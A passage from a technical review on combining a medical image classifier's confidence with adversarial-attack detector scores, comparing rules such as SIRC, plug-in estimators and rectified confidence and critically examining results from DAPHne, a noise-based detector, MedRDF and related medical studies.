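The product rule multiplies the confidence c by q, the probability that the image is clean, as in the worked example with the noise test. A raw detector score can't be used as q, because q must be a real probability, and calculating it requires a figure for the share of images that are attacked.

Xia and Bouganis point out that adding a constant to one of two raw scores can change how their product ranks images. For example, if a detector gives higher scores to normal-looking images, an image with a confidence of 0.9 and a detector score of 2 has a product of 1.8, while one with a confidence of 0.6 and a detector score of 4 has a product of 2.4, so the less confident diagnosis ranks higher. Adding 10 to both detector scores gives products of 10.8 and 8.4, which reverses the order even though the constant adds no information about either image. A weighted sum keeps the same order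 because the constant shifts every combined score equally.

If the detector score is on the right scale, adding and multiplying turn out to be nearly the same thing. Let g be the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the detector's result is among attacked images than among clean ones. For the noise test, g is about 32 for a flag and 1/19 for no flag. Let k be the odds of an attack before the detector runs, so k is about 0.01 for an attack share of 1%. Bayes' rule gives q = 1 / (1 + k × g). A hospital that refers a case when c × q is below some cut-off t therefore refers it when

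c − t × k × g < t

This is a weighted sum of the confidence and the likelihood ratio, with weight t × k. For any one cut-off, whether the rule uses a sum or a product matters much less than which scale it uses for the detector score.

### Learned combinations

A hospital can also leave the formula to a model trained on past cases. Logistic regression, the simplest option, estimates the chance that a diagnosis is correct by applying the sigmoid function to

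a + b × z − w × u

Here z is the logit of the confidence. Training fits a, b and w to diagnoses that the hospital knows to be right or wrong, so nobody has to guess the weights and scales. But the hospital needs labelled attacked images as well as clean ones, and must decide how many of each to include. A model trained on equal numbers would assign far too little confidence to flagged diagnoses at a hospital where attacks are rare.

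Logistic regression is also vulnerable to an attacker who can raise the classifier's confidence far enough to cancel out a flag. At an attack share of 1%, a flagged diagnosis has at most a 76% chance of being correct, as in the veto example, but the sigmoid's output approaches 1 as z grows. Suppose that b is 1 and a flag subtracts the amount that makes the regression's output correct at a confidence of 0.97. The regression would then give a flagged diagnosis with a confidence of 0.9999 a 99.9% chance of being correct. Fitting a separate b for flagged images would help, because the regression could then give confidence little weight when there is a flag.

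*Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a more flexible model, NeighborAgg, which combines the classifier's output probabilities with the image's distances to its nearest training images in each class. These distances resemble what neighbourhood-based attack detectors measure. A small neural network takes both lists of numbers and learns from labelled validation images how much weight to give each. On one table of satellite measurements, the learned weights for the two lists had a correlation of −0.90, so the network gave more weight to the neighbour distances for classes where it gave less to the classifier's probabilities.

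On seven tabular datasets, the combination did better than either list alone. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.875, against 0.837 for confidence alone. TrustScore, which uses only distances and requires no training, reached 0.870, so learning to combine the signals added little. The experiments measured how well the model found ordinary mistakes, so the gains may not carry over to attacks.

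### The best rule for unfamiliar images

For unfamiliar images, researchers have worked out which rule is best. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, begin by giving each kind of mistake a cost:

- c_in for referring a familiar image.
- c_out for accepting an unfamiliar one.
- 1 − c_in − c_out for accepting a familiar image that the classifier gets wrong.

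Correct diagnoses cost nothing, and neither does referring an unfamiliar image.

Now consider a single image x. Let p_in(x) and p_out(x) be how common such an image is among familiar and unfamiliar images, and let m(x) be the true probability of its most likely diagnosis if it is familiar. Referring the image contributes c_in × p_in(x) to the total cost. Accepting it contributes (1 − c_in − c_out) × p_in(x) × (1 − m(x)) for possible misdiagnosis, plus c_out × p_out(x) in case it is unfamiliar. The best rule takes the cheaper action for every image. Dividing both sides by p_in(x) shows that it should refer the image if

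(1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − m(x)) + c_out × p_out(x) / p_in(x) > c_in

Nobody knows m(x) or the ratio exactly, so Narasimhan and colleagues plug in estimates. The classifier's confidence stands in for m(x), and a detector's score s stands in for p_in(x) / p_out(x). After rearranging, the plug-in rule refers the case if

(1 − c_in − c_out) × confidence + c_out × (−1/s) < 1 − 2c_in − c_out

The score s is high for familiar images, whereas an attack detector's score rises with suspicion. The rule uses s in the form −1/s. If both estimates are exact, the rule is optimal because its inequality is a rearrangement of the optimal one, and it then uses a weighted sum of the confidence and the likelihood ratio. The rule uses only the confidence when c_out is 0 and only the detector score when c_in + c_out is 1.

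The same rule can be applied to attacked images instead of unfamiliar ones, and c_out then determines how much a flag matters. Suppose c_in is 0.15, so a referral counts a little less than a fifth as much as a wrong diagnosis, and the detector has the likelihood ratios of the noise test. With c_out at 0.001, the rule refers unflagged diagnoses with a confidence below 0.82 and flagged ones below 0.86, so a flag barely matters. With c_out at 0.01, the threshold for unflagged diagnoses is still 0.82, but the rule refers every flagged one, as a veto would.

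These values of c_out are small because the cost reflects both how often attacks happen and how much harm they do. If accepting an attacked image is as bad as any other wrong diagnosis, the values correspond to about 0.1% and 1.2% of images being attacked.

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, prove a similar result for a system that must accept at least a fraction M of familiar images. The best rule refers a case if

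(1 − m(x)) + [α × M / (1 − α)] × g(x)

exceeds a cut-off, where g(x) is the likelihood ratio p_out(x) / p_in(x) and α says how much accepting unfamiliar images matters compared with misdiagnosing familiar ones. The share of unfamiliar images appears nowhere in their formulation, which they count as an advantage because that share is unknown and often changes. But someone has to choose α, and it is hard to say how much accepting attacked images matters without some idea of how many there are.

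Franc and colleagues also prove that no method that learns from familiar images alone can get arbitrarily close to the best rule for every possible kind of unfamiliar image. A detector built only from clean images therefore has to assume something about what attacked images look like. Franc and colleagues address this by adding unlabelled images collected while the system is in use, some of which are unfamiliar. This would be harder for rare attacks, because if 0.1% of images were attacked, a log of 10,000 would contain about ten attacked ones.

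### SIRC

Xia and Bouganis had proposed a different formula a year before the plug-in rule. Their Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC) leaves the ranking by confidence almost untouched for normal-looking images and changes it only when the image looks odd:

combined score = −(1 − c) × (1 + e^(−b(v − a)))

Here c is the confidence and v is a second score, which is lower for unfamiliar images. One choice for v is the negative of the residual, which measures how much of the image's feature list lies outside the main directions in which the training images vary. Xia and Bouganis set a to three standard deviations below the mean of v on familiar images and b to one divided by that standard deviation, so setting them requires no unfamiliar images.

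We can read the formula as the doubt, 1 − c, multiplied by a penalty. For an image with an average v, the penalty is 1 + e^(−3), or 1.05, so the doubt hardly changes. The penalty is 2 when v is three standard deviations below average and 21 when v is six below. In that last case, a diagnosis with a confidence of 0.97 has a penalized doubt of 0.03 × 21 = 0.63, the same as a diagnosis with a confidence of 0.40 on an average image.

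The main experiments used a network trained on ordinary photographs in 200 classes and tested it on nine collections of unfamiliar images, including colonoscopy frames. For each score, the threshold accepted 95% of the network's correct answers, and lower numbers in the table are better. The energy score is computed from all the logits, and ViM is a weighted sum of energy and the residual.

| Score | Wrong answers accepted | Unfamiliar images accepted (average) | Colonoscopy frames accepted |
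|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 52.1% | 43.3% | 26.5% |
| Energy | 69.8% | 35.3% | 14.2% |
| ViM | 78.1% | 38.1% | 44.6% |
| SIRC (confidence and residual) | 52.1% | 35.0% | 27.3% |

SIRC caught more unfamiliar images than confidence alone and was no worse at catching ordinary mistakes. The residual alone was worse than guessing on the colonoscopy frames, so that column shows how each rule performs when the second score fails. SIRC scored less than one percentage point below plain confidence there, while ViM scored 30 points below energy. Adding the scores only partly explains why ViM was poor at detecting wrong answers, because energy was already poor at it.

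Narasimhan et al. and Franc et al. both point out that the optimal rule doesn't have SIRC's form. The difference is easiest to see when the confidence c is 1. The doubt is then zero, so SIRC gives the diagnosis the best possible score no matter how odd the image is. The optimal rule would still refer the image if the likelihood ratio were large enough.

Whether the optimal form does better in practice depends on the detector. When Narasimhan and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the plug-in rule usually had a lower average penalty than SIRC. On larger photographs, with the residual as the detector score, it did better than SIRC on five of eight collections of unfamiliar images and worse on three. It did worse on all eight when the detector score was the overall size of the feature list. The proof that the plug-in rule is optimal assumes ideal scores.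 SIRC limits the damage from a bad score, so a hospital that doesn't know how good its detector is could reasonably prefer SIRC.

### When an adversary chooses the images

The proof that the plug-in rule is optimal compares the loss from accepting each image with the loss from referring it. This comparison assumes that p_out(x), the distribution of unfamiliar images, stays the same whatever rule the hospital adopts. But an adversary who knows the rule can send images that it accepts. The rule accepts these images because they were rare among the attacks used to estimate the likelihood ratio. Once they become common, p_out(x) has changed and the old rule is no longer optimal.

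The guarantee for imperfect scores fails for a related reason. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that the plug-in rule's extra loss is small if the errors in the confidence and the detector score are small on average over an equal mix of familiar and unfamiliar images. But an attacker who searches for the alteration that best fools the classifier is looking for images on which the confidence is badly wrong, not average ones.

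SIRC assumes that confidence is lower for unfamiliar images than for correctly diagnosed ones, but a PGD attack can make it higher. An attacked image six standard deviations from normal, with a confidence of 0.9999, gets a doubt score of only 0.002, while an average image with a confidence of 0.97 gets 0.03. SIRC would therefore rank the attacked image as more trustworthy.

Both rules may still work against attackers who don't know about the detector, since their images form a more or less fixed population. Even then, the penalty c_out fits attacked images less well than unfamiliar ones, for which none of the classifier's options is correct. The classifier sometimes still diagnoses an attacked chest X-ray correctly, and applying c_out to every accepted attack counts those diagnoses as mistakes.

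### Rectified confidence

In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) designed a combined score for classifiers that may be attacked. They start from true confidence, the probability the classifier gives to the correct diagnosis. If the classifier predicts pneumonia with a confidence of 0.97 and the patient has pneumonia, the true confidence is also 0.97. If the patient is healthy, it is at most 0.03.

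In general, among diagnoses with a confidence above 0.5, the true confidence is above 0.5 for every correct diagnosis and below 0.5 for every wrong one. This holds for attacked and clean images alike, but using it directly requires knowing the correct diagnosis. Pang and colleagues therefore train a small extra network to estimate the true confidence. It takes the classifier's features and outputs a number A between 0 and 1, and the rectified confidence is the product

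R = c × A

Ideally, A equals 1 when the diagnosis is correct and the true confidence divided by c when it is wrong. Training adjusts the extra network to bring R close to the true confidence, using a cross-entropy loss. Unlike the other rules, this method needs a new classifier, because the classifier and the extra network are trained together on attacked images.

Their main theorem gives the accuracy required of A. Suppose A is within ξ/2 of its ideal value for two images, with ξ less than 1, and both diagnoses have a confidence above 1/(2 − ξ). If one diagnosis is correct and the other wrong, R is above 0.5 for the correct one and below 0.5 for the wrong one.

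If ξ is 0.2, A may be off by up to 0.1 and the confidence must exceed 0.56. For a correct diagnosis with a confidence of 0.97, A is then at least 0.9 and R is at least 0.87. For a wrong diagnosis with the same confidence, the ideal A is at most 0.03 / 0.97, or 0.031, so the actual A is at most 0.131 and R is at most 0.13.

Pang and colleagues conclude that an adversary can't fool the diagnosis and the rectified confidence at the same time. This follows only where A stays accurate, which on an attacked image largely means that the attacker hasn't fooled the detector. Nobody can check ξ when the system is in use, because that would require the correct diagnosis. Pang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the guarantee covers only some images, about half of the attacked ones in one of their tests. They liken the difficulty of reaching ξ = 0.1 to that of a 20-class classification problem,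 a rough analogy that suggests 70% to 90% of clean test photographs would qualify.

The measured gains are small. On CIFAR-10, the researchers set each threshold to reject at most 5% of the correctly classified photographs and used R alone, without the cut-off on confidence that the theorem requires. Under a ten-step PGD attack, accuracy on the accepted photographs was 57.4% with ordinary confidence and 58.5% with rectification. Rejecting by the true confidence, which requires knowing the correct answers, gave 88.8%. The idea is therefore promising, but the extra network achieved only a small part of the possible improvement.

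The same experiments are discouraging for detectors that measure how unusual an image is in feature space. When a classifier trained on attacked photographs faced a longer PGD attack, kernel density separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.588, compared with 0.768 for confidence and 0.776 for R. Kernel density had an AUC above 0.99 in the medical experiments of Ma and colleagues, but there it only had to separate clean images from attacked ones.

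Pang and colleagues also tested five versions of an adaptive attack, which aimed to change the classification and raise R together, and report that R still did better than the alternatives. In another test, they used the CW attack to search for the smallest alteration that fooled the classifier while keeping R above its median for the training photographs. This alteration had to be 2.6 times as large as one that fooled the classifier alone. The ratio was also about 2.6 for a rejection score computed from the logits by an energy formula, which suggests that much of the protection comes from having any second score to fool.

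Chen and colleagues later tested rectified confidence and other methods under stronger adaptive attacks. Their own method, which rejects an image if small changes to the image alter the prediction, did better. On CIFAR-10 it reduced the total loss, including the penalty for rejecting slightly altered images, by at least 7.3%.

### One number or two

There is a reasonable case against merging the signals at all, because a detector flag and a low confidence call for different responses. After a flag, somebody should check where the file came from, compare it with the original on the scanner and look for other altered images from the same source. After a low confidence, a radiologist should give the image a second reading. Checking the origin of an image that is merely hard to interpret wastes time, and a second reading does not stop whoever is altering the files.

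A merged score can be the same for a flagged diagnosis and an unflagged one. In the noise-test example, at an attack share of 1%, a flagged diagnosis with a confidence of 0.97 has a 74% chance of being correct, and so does an unflagged one with a confidence of 0.74. If the hospital discovers an attack under way and raises its estimate of the attack share to 10%, the chance falls to 22% for the flagged diagnosis but stays at about 74% for the unflagged one. The hospital cannot make this correction if it has kept only the merged score.

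Xia and Bouganis argue that confusing uncertainty about an unfamiliar image with uncertainty about a difficult familiar one may do no harm if the system should reject both. This is the main argument against the view, often expressed by researchers, that a system should distinguish the two.

The alterations are too slight for a radiologist to notice, so the altered scan will usually show a radiologist the same anatomy as the original. The radiologist can then diagnose the patient without knowing about the attack. Referral therefore deals with both kinds of doubt about this diagnosis, but it doesn't protect the hospital's other patients whose scans later pass through the same compromised computer.

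Merging the scores also gives a department a single order of priority, which it needs if it has time to give only 20 images a day a second reading. Physicians who see the confidence and the flag separately have to combine them in their heads, which makes the base rate fallacy more likely.

A hospital can get most of both benefits by showing one level along with its reason. In the grid, image B could be labeled "low: possible tampering" and image C "low: classifier unsure". D would get both reasons and need both responses. Grids make this easy because every cell has its own explanation. With a weighted sum, the system can name whichever signal lowered the score more, and with a product, whichever factor is smaller. The output of a neural network such as NeighborAgg is harder to explain, so its level would have to appear beside the original flag and confidence.

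## Combined scores tested on medical images

DAPHne, a detector that Babuc built for microscope images of tissue and cells, uses a method close to a weighted sum of confidence and detector score. It adds a measure of low confidence to a measure of how sharply the output would change if the image changed slightly. Malatyński and Jaworek-Jaworkowska keep confidence and detector score separate, and check whether their noise test catches more attacks on images that the classifier had diagnosed confidently. Several older medical systems also use both a classifier and some defence against attacks. One of them provides a count of how many diagnoses were right at each level of trust, which the two newer studies lack.

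### DAPHne's score

DAPHne starts from the same calculation as an attacker. It treats the classifier's own diagnosis as the correct label, works out the slope of the loss for every pixel, and reduces all the slopes to one number, the gradient size (the square root of the sum of their squares). If the gradient size is large, a small change in the image could change the output a lot, which tends to happen near the boundary between two diagnoses. Babuc rescales the gradient size using clean images and combines the result, g, with the confidence c:

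S = a × g + (1 − a) × (1 − c)

The weight a lies between 0 and 1. DAPHne flags an image if S is above a threshold that only about 2% of clean validation images exceed. Neither the score nor the threshold requires attacked images, and the check takes one extra backward pass through the network.

This is the rule c − w × u, apart from its scale and direction, where the detector score u is g and the weight w is a / (1 − a). Equal weights (a = 0.5) give w = 1, and a = 0.7 gives w of about 2.3.

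Suppose that a is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.25. A diagnosis with a confidence of 0.97 and a g of 0.1 scores 0.065 and passes. If g were 0.6, the score would be 0.315 and DAPHne would flag the image. DAPHne would also flag an unaltered image of a cell that is hard to classify, with a confidence of 0.55 and a g of 0.1, because it would score 0.275. A flag can therefore indicate either possible tampering or low classifier confidence. In Babuc's experiments, every flag on a clean image counts as a false alarm, even if the diagnosis was wrong and a physician would have wanted the warning.

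### What DAPHne detected

Babuc used a dataset of 4,049 images of single cells from Pap smears, in five categories, and another of 76 gastrointestinal lesions, in three categories. Babuc used 15% of the images in each dataset for testing, about 607 cells and 11 lesions. Two of the four classifiers, AD-ZeroNAS and Bionnica, came from Babuc's earlier work, and the other two, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, are standard designs.

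The attacks were FGSM, PGD with ten steps, and a generative adversarial network (GAN). In the GAN attack, one network learns to alter images to cause wrong diagnoses, while a second network trains it to keep the tissue looking natural. Unlike FGSM and PGD, this attack has no fixed limit on how much each pixel can change.

The most useful experiment compares S with each of its two parts, at a false alarm rate of about 2%:

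| Score | AUC, FGSM and PGD | AUC, GAN | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 0.78 | 0.62 | 55.9% | 2.0% |
| Gradient alone | 0.86 | 0.80 | 73.4% | 2.2% |
| Both, a = 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 83.2% | 2.0% |
| Both, a = 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 84.7% | 2.0% |
| Both, a = 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 86.1% | 2.0% |

With equal weights, the combination detected 11 percentage points more attacks than the gradient alone and 29 more than confidence alone. The choice of weight made little difference. On about 600 test images, a detection rate near 85% has a margin of error of roughly three points, so chance could explain the differences among the three combined rows, but not the improvement over the gradient alone.

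If 1% of a hospital's 100,000 images were attacked, confidence alone would miss 441 of the 1,000 attacks, the gradient alone 266 and the equal-weight combination 153. Most flags would still be false alarms. About 22% of the images flagged by confidence alone would have been attacked, compared with 30% of those flagged by the combination.

DAPHne's lead over other detectors depends on the attack. Against PGD with ε at 8/255, it detected 92.3% of attacked images, while the next best method, local intrinsic dimension, detected 84.9%. Against FGSM with ε at 2/255, it detected 84.6%, only two percentage points more than the best alternative. Its AUC for that attack was 0.90, lower than local intrinsic dimension's 0.92.

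For every flagged image, DAPHne also logs the diagnosis, the confidence, the gradient size, the score and the threshold, so a physician or security officer could look up which of the two signals caused the flag. Babuc gives no results for the log.

### Reasons for caution about DAPHne

DAPHne is based on the assumption that attacks lower the classifier's confidence. They did in Babuc's experiments, where low confidence separated PGD images from clean ones with an AUC of 0.77 to 0.79. But *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* reports that PGD raised the confidence in experiments on ordinary photographs. If the same happened at a hospital, the confidence term would help the attacker. With equal weights, an attack that raised the confidence from 0.80 to 0.99 would lower the score by 0.095. The gradient may not make up for this, since it also tends to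 shrink as the confidence approaches 1.

It is hard to tell why the two studies disagree, because Babuc reports neither the classifiers' accuracy nor the share of attacks that changed a diagnosis. If many attacks failed or only just succeeded, they would have left the classifier with low confidence, which would then be a good sign of an attack. In that case, attacks by a more determined attacker would be harder to detect than those in the table.

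The GAN results include a column headed "confidence prediction", which gives 0.95 for DAPHne and 0.90 to 0.94 for the other detectors. Higher values are marked as better, but Babuc doesn't define the measure. It is unlikely to be the classifier's average confidence on all the images, because changing the detector would not normally change that. It could be the average over the images each detector accepted, but that would not show how many of those diagnoses were correct.

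Two other results look too similar. DAPHne has the same detection rate (81.6%) and AUC (0.88) on GAN attacks alone as it has with AD-ZeroNAS on a mixture of FGSM, PGD and GAN attacks. The rate should be higher on the mixture, because DAPHne detected between 84.6% and 92.3% of the FGSM and PGD images in the main comparison. Babuc does not name the classifier used for the GAN results. The match may be a coincidence between two classifiers or a copying error. Detection rates on the mixture were 77.5% to 79.4% with the other three classifiers, so it may be safer for a hospital using DAPHne with its own network to expect a rate just under 80% than one of 85% or 90%.

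The lesion dataset provides almost no evidence. It has only 11 test lesions, so each one changes the detection rate by nine percentage points. The threshold would be set on only about 11 validation lesions, too few to estimate the score that 2% of clean lesions would exceed. It would depend almost entirely on the most unusual of those lesions.

Babuc did not test an attacker who knows about DAPHne and tries to keep S low, and leaves this to future work.

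### The noise test across networks and scans

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska found that the noise test averaged 94.8% detection and 3.0% false alarms across 36 combinations of three networks (ResNet50V2, InceptionV3 and ViT-B16), three kinds of image and four attacks (FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool). The classifiers were 89% to 99% accurate on clean images.

Individual detection rates ranged from 81.7%, for FGSM on retinal photographs with ResNet50V2, to 99.8%, for DeepFool on brain MRI with the same network. ViT-B16 had the lowest average on all three kinds of image, and its lowest was 89.0%, on retinal photographs.

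The averages are probably also a little optimistic, because the researchers adjusted the strength of the noise. On a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, the best strength ranged from 0.02 to 0.05 depending on the network and the kind of image, and was 0.01 for DeepFool, which makes smaller alterations. False alarms come from clean images, which neither attack has altered, yet the rate averaged 2.5% in the DeepFool tests and 3.5% in the FGSM tests. The weaker noise in the DeepFool tests would explain most of this difference. A hospital has to choose one strength before it knows which attack is coming, or run the test several times and accept more false alarms.

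Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska also compared the noise test with the Mahalanobis detector. They report that the Mahalanobis detector was less accurate on every network and raised more false alarms, but they give no figures.

### Does the detector do better on confident cases?

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska reason that a hospital would act on a classifier's diagnosis only if the classifier was confident, so the detector's performance on those cases is what matters. They kept only those of the 624 chest X-rays in their test set for which the classifier's output on the original image was close to the correct answer. This test included failed attacks, and they set the detector's threshold by hand.

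| Probability of the true diagnosis on the original X-ray | X-rays | Attacked versions detected | Clean versions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 429 | 98.0% | 1.8% |
| Above 0.7 | 481 | 97.4% | 2.4% |
| Above 0.6 | 529 | 95.9% | 2.8% |
| Above 0.5 | 557 | 93.8% | 3.0% |
| Any | 624 | 86.1% | 3.0% |

Keeping only the 69% of X-rays with the highest confidence raised the detection rate from 86.1% to 98.0% and lowered the false alarm rate. The two signals appear to work well together, because the detector is most reliable on the X-rays where a physician would want to rely on the classifier.

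The rows overlap, which makes the detection rate seem to fall less steeply with the true diagnosis's probability than it does. If the threshold was the same throughout, subtracting each row from the next gives the detection rate for each separate group. The rate was 92% for X-rays whose true diagnosis had a probability between 0.7 and 0.8, 81% for those between 0.6 and 0.7, 53% for those between 0.5 and 0.6, and 22% for the 67 X-rays below 0.5.

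The classifier had misdiagnosed those 67 X-rays before anyone attacked them. Leaving them out accounts for about two-thirds of the rise from 86.1% to 98.0%. Their detection rate was probably low because an attack that stops as soon as the diagnosis is wrong makes little or no change to an image the classifier already gets wrong. Many of these "attacked" X-rays may therefore have been almost unaltered. If so, the 93.8% for the other 557 is a fairer estimate than 86.1% of how often the detector notices real tampering, including failed attacks.

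By the same subtraction, the detector flagged about 17 of the 557 clean X-rays that the classifier diagnosed correctly (3.0%) and one or two of the 67 that it misdiagnosed (2.4%). A flag on a clean X-ray was therefore no sign that the diagnosis was wrong. The numbers are small, but they agree with the worked example's assumption that the classifier is right equally often on flagged and unflagged clean images with the same confidence.

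### Why a hospital could not copy this test

The researchers sorted the X-rays by the classifier's output on the original image, and an X-ray had to be classified both confidently and correctly to be in the top group. A hospital that receives an attacked image couldn't sort it this way, because it has neither the original image nor the correct diagnosis. It has only the classifier's confidence in the attacked image, which may be quite different from its confidence in the original.

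A realistic test would sort the attacked images by their own confidence. The results might look very different, because the iterative attacks in this study stopped as soon as the diagnosis changed. Such an attack can leave the classifier giving the wrong diagnosis with a confidence not far above 0.5. If a hospital referred every diagnosis with a confidence below 0.8, it would refer many of these images even without a detector.

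Stopping early may also make the attacks easier to detect. The noise test measures movement in the output probability, and the sigmoid function is steepest at a probability of 0.5. If noise lowers the logit by 1, a probability of 0.50 falls to 0.27, but a probability of 0.97 falls only to 0.92. The clean X-rays show the same effect. The detector flagged 7% of those whose true diagnosis had a probability between 0.5 and 0.8, compared with 1.8% of those above 0.8. An attacker who kept going after the diagnosis changed could produce a confident wrong answer whose probability moves less under noise. Such images would pass a confidence cut-off, and the experiment does not show how many of them the detector would catch.

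Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska also write that discarding low-confidence images allows the method to detect "as much as 100%" of attacked images. No row of their results supports this, and the highest figure in the confidence test is 98.0%. A smaller inconsistency is that the classifier in this test was right on 557 of 624 X-rays, or 89%, while they report 94% accuracy for their ResNet50V2 chest X-ray classifier. They may have used a different version of the network.

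### A hardened classifier behind a detector

*Defending against adversarial attacks on medical imaging AI system, classification or detection?* (Li, Pan and Zhu, 2020) describes an earlier system that uses a veto. It combines a detector with a hardened classifier, meaning one trained on attacked images as well as clean ones. The classifier chooses among four diagnoses for retinal scans made with optical coherence tomography (OCT), which shows the layers of the retina in cross-section. Because labelled medical images are scarce, the training also uses 1,000 unlabelled scans, with the classifier's own predictions as labels.

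The detector uses the features just before the classifier's last layer. For each diagnosis, it fits a Gaussian mixture, a sum of several bell-shaped distributions, to the features of clean training scans. It rejects any scan whose features fall where clean scans are rare, regardless of the classifier's confidence, and the classifier diagnoses the rest. The detector is supposed to remove attacked scans with very unusual features, while the hardened classifier is supposed to correctly diagnose those with nearly normal features.

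Hardening the classifier prevented most of the errors caused by a weak attack. PGD with ε at 0.005 fooled an ordinary classifier on 885 of 1,000 scans and the hardened one on 136. The detector separated these 136 from 1,000 clean scans with an average area under the precision–recall curve of 0.973, where 1 is perfect. This measure combines the share of attacks found with the share of flags that are right, so unlike the AUC it depends on the proportion of attacked scans. The 0.973 is therefore not strictly comparable with the 0.852 for the ordinary classifier, which came from a test with 885 attacked scans.

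Li and colleagues also propose a measure of risk that counts three kinds of failure equally:

- The system accepts a clean scan and misdiagnoses it.
- The system rejects a clean scan.
- The system accepts an attacked scan and misdiagnoses it.

Rejecting an attacked scan adds no penalty. The risk is the total penalty divided by 1,000, and it can exceed 1 because the test has 1,000 clean scans and 1,000 attacked ones. Without the detector, the hardened classifier had a risk of 0.223, which matches its 223 mistakes, 136 on attacked scans and 87 on clean ones.

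Adding the detector lowered the risk only to 0.215, a net reduction of eight failures. Either it caught few of the 136 successful attacks at the threshold Li and colleagues chose, or it rejected almost as many correctly diagnosed clean scans as attacks. When they doubled ε to 0.01, the hardened classifier's accuracy on attacked scans fell to 17.5%, and the detector helped far more, cutting the risk from 0.912 to 0.450.

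Half of the scans in this test were attacked. With no attacks, the detector could never lower the risk, because rejecting a clean scan counts as a failure whether or not the classifier would have diagnosed it correctly. At a hospital where attacks are rare and weak, the detector could easily do more harm than good by this measure. But the measure is harsh, because it treats sending a healthy patient's scan to a radiologist as equal to a misdiagnosis. A hospital that considered referrals less serious than misdiagnoses would find the detector more attractive.

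### Systems that use only part of the classifier's output

Some medical defences combine an attack detector with only part of the classifier's output. In *Medical Aegis*, Yao, He and Zhou (2021) train a separate detector for each diagnosis. The system first compresses the image slightly to weaken any alterations. If the classifier then diagnoses pneumonia, the pneumonia detector checks whether the image's features resemble those of real pneumonia X-rays. It was trained to distinguish these from other X-rays altered to pass as pneumonia. The system uses the diagnosis to choose the detector but does not use its probability, so pneumonia diagnoses at 0.55 and 0.99 get the same check.

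On chest X-rays and retinal photographs, this system separated clean images from attacked ones with an AUC of at least 0.98, even when the attacker knew every detail of the detector. Its AUC was lower, at 0.92 to 0.94, against an ordinary CW attack on retinal photographs. Each detector checks whether an image looks like a real example of the diagnosis, so it might also reject some of the classifier's ordinary mistakes, but Yao and colleagues did not test this.

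A more recent system uses a weighted sum that leaves out the diagnosis. Chahid, Chahid and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Statistical Invariants to Fortify CNN-Based Medical Diagnostics Against Adversarial Perturbations*, add 0.4 times the output of a neural network to 0.6 times the output of a random forest, which is a vote among many decision trees. The random forest uses simple statistics, such as how lopsided the distribution of pixel values is and how disordered the fine detail is. Both outputs estimate whether an X-ray has been attacked, so their sum is a detector score, which a hospital would still have to combine with the classifier's confidence in its diagnosis.

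Chahid and colleagues' result is still a useful comparison for DAPHne, because it shows how much a second signal adds when both are used to judge the same thing. With ε at 0.006, the neural network alone had an AUC of 0.901 and the weighted sum 0.919. With ε at 0.003, the AUCs were 0.842 and 0.863. These gains of about 0.02 are much smaller than DAPHne's gain of 0.07 over its gradient alone, although the datasets and attacks differ too much for a close comparison. Chahid and colleagues chose the weights by trying many values on a validation set of clean and attacked X-rays, whereas DAPHne needs no attacked images.

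### Measuring whether the diagnosis is right

Babuc, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, Yao and colleagues, and Chahid and colleagues measured how well a score separates attacked images from clean ones. None of them reports how many diagnoses were correct among the images the system accepted or among those it flagged. Li and colleagues add misdiagnoses and rejected clean scans together in one risk figure, so it doesn't show how far to trust an accepted diagnosis.

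Research on referral has long measured this for confidence alone. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) cites a 2017 study of diabetic retinopathy by Leibig and colleagues, in which referring the least confident cases raised the accuracy of the remaining diagnoses. Babuc already has the diagnosis, correct label and score for every test image, and could easily add the same measurement to a test of DAPHne by counting the correct diagnoses above and below the threshold, separately for clean and attacked images.

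*MedRDF* (Xu, Zhang and Zhang, 2021), an older medical study, takes a similar approach, replacing the classifier's single answer with a vote. It makes 10,000 copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, removes most of the noise by smoothing, and runs the classifier on each copy. The most common answer becomes the diagnosis. If the top two answers are almost tied, the system abstains.

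As in the noise test, random noise should push most copies of an attacked image back towards the correct diagnosis. On chest X-rays classified as COVID-19, viral pneumonia or normal, PGD with 100 steps and ε at 8/255 reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier from 92.6% to zero. With voting across noisy copies, the accuracy was 91.6% on clean X-rays and 91.2% on attacked ones. Voting takes extra time, about four seconds per X-ray in a test with a smaller network. The classifier must also tolerate noise. Without smoothing, the accuracy of another network, AG-Sononet-16, fell to 28.2% even on clean X-rays.

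The system reports its confidence as a "robust metric" (RM):

RM = K × (n_A − n_B) / n

K is the number of possible diagnoses, n is the number of copies, and n_A and n_B are the votes for the top two answers. If 6,000 of 10,000 copies are labelled COVID-19 and 3,000 viral pneumonia, the RM is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. The RM can be as large as K, so it is not a probability.

It does guarantee a minimum share of the vote. The runner-up has RM / K less of the vote than the winner, and no other answer can have more than the runner-up. Since all the shares add up to 1, the winner's share must be at least

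1/K + (K − 1) × RM / K²

With three diagnoses and an RM of 1, this is 5/9, or about 56%. Xu and colleagues suggest that a physician should accept a diagnosis if the RM is at least 1 and re-evaluate it otherwise. Their results for the chest X-rays show how often the diagnoses in each of these two groups were correct:

| Classifier | X-rays | Share with RM of 1 or more | Correct, RM of 1 or more | Correct, RM below 1 |
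|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Clean | 92.2% | 98.5% | 8% |
| ResNet-50 | PGD | 91.0% | 99.1% | 13% |
| ResNet-50 | CW | 91.2% | 99.1% | 11% |
| AG-Sononet-16 | Clean | 86.6% | 97.7% | 18% |
| AG-Sononet-16 | PGD | 89.0% | 98.2% | 16% |
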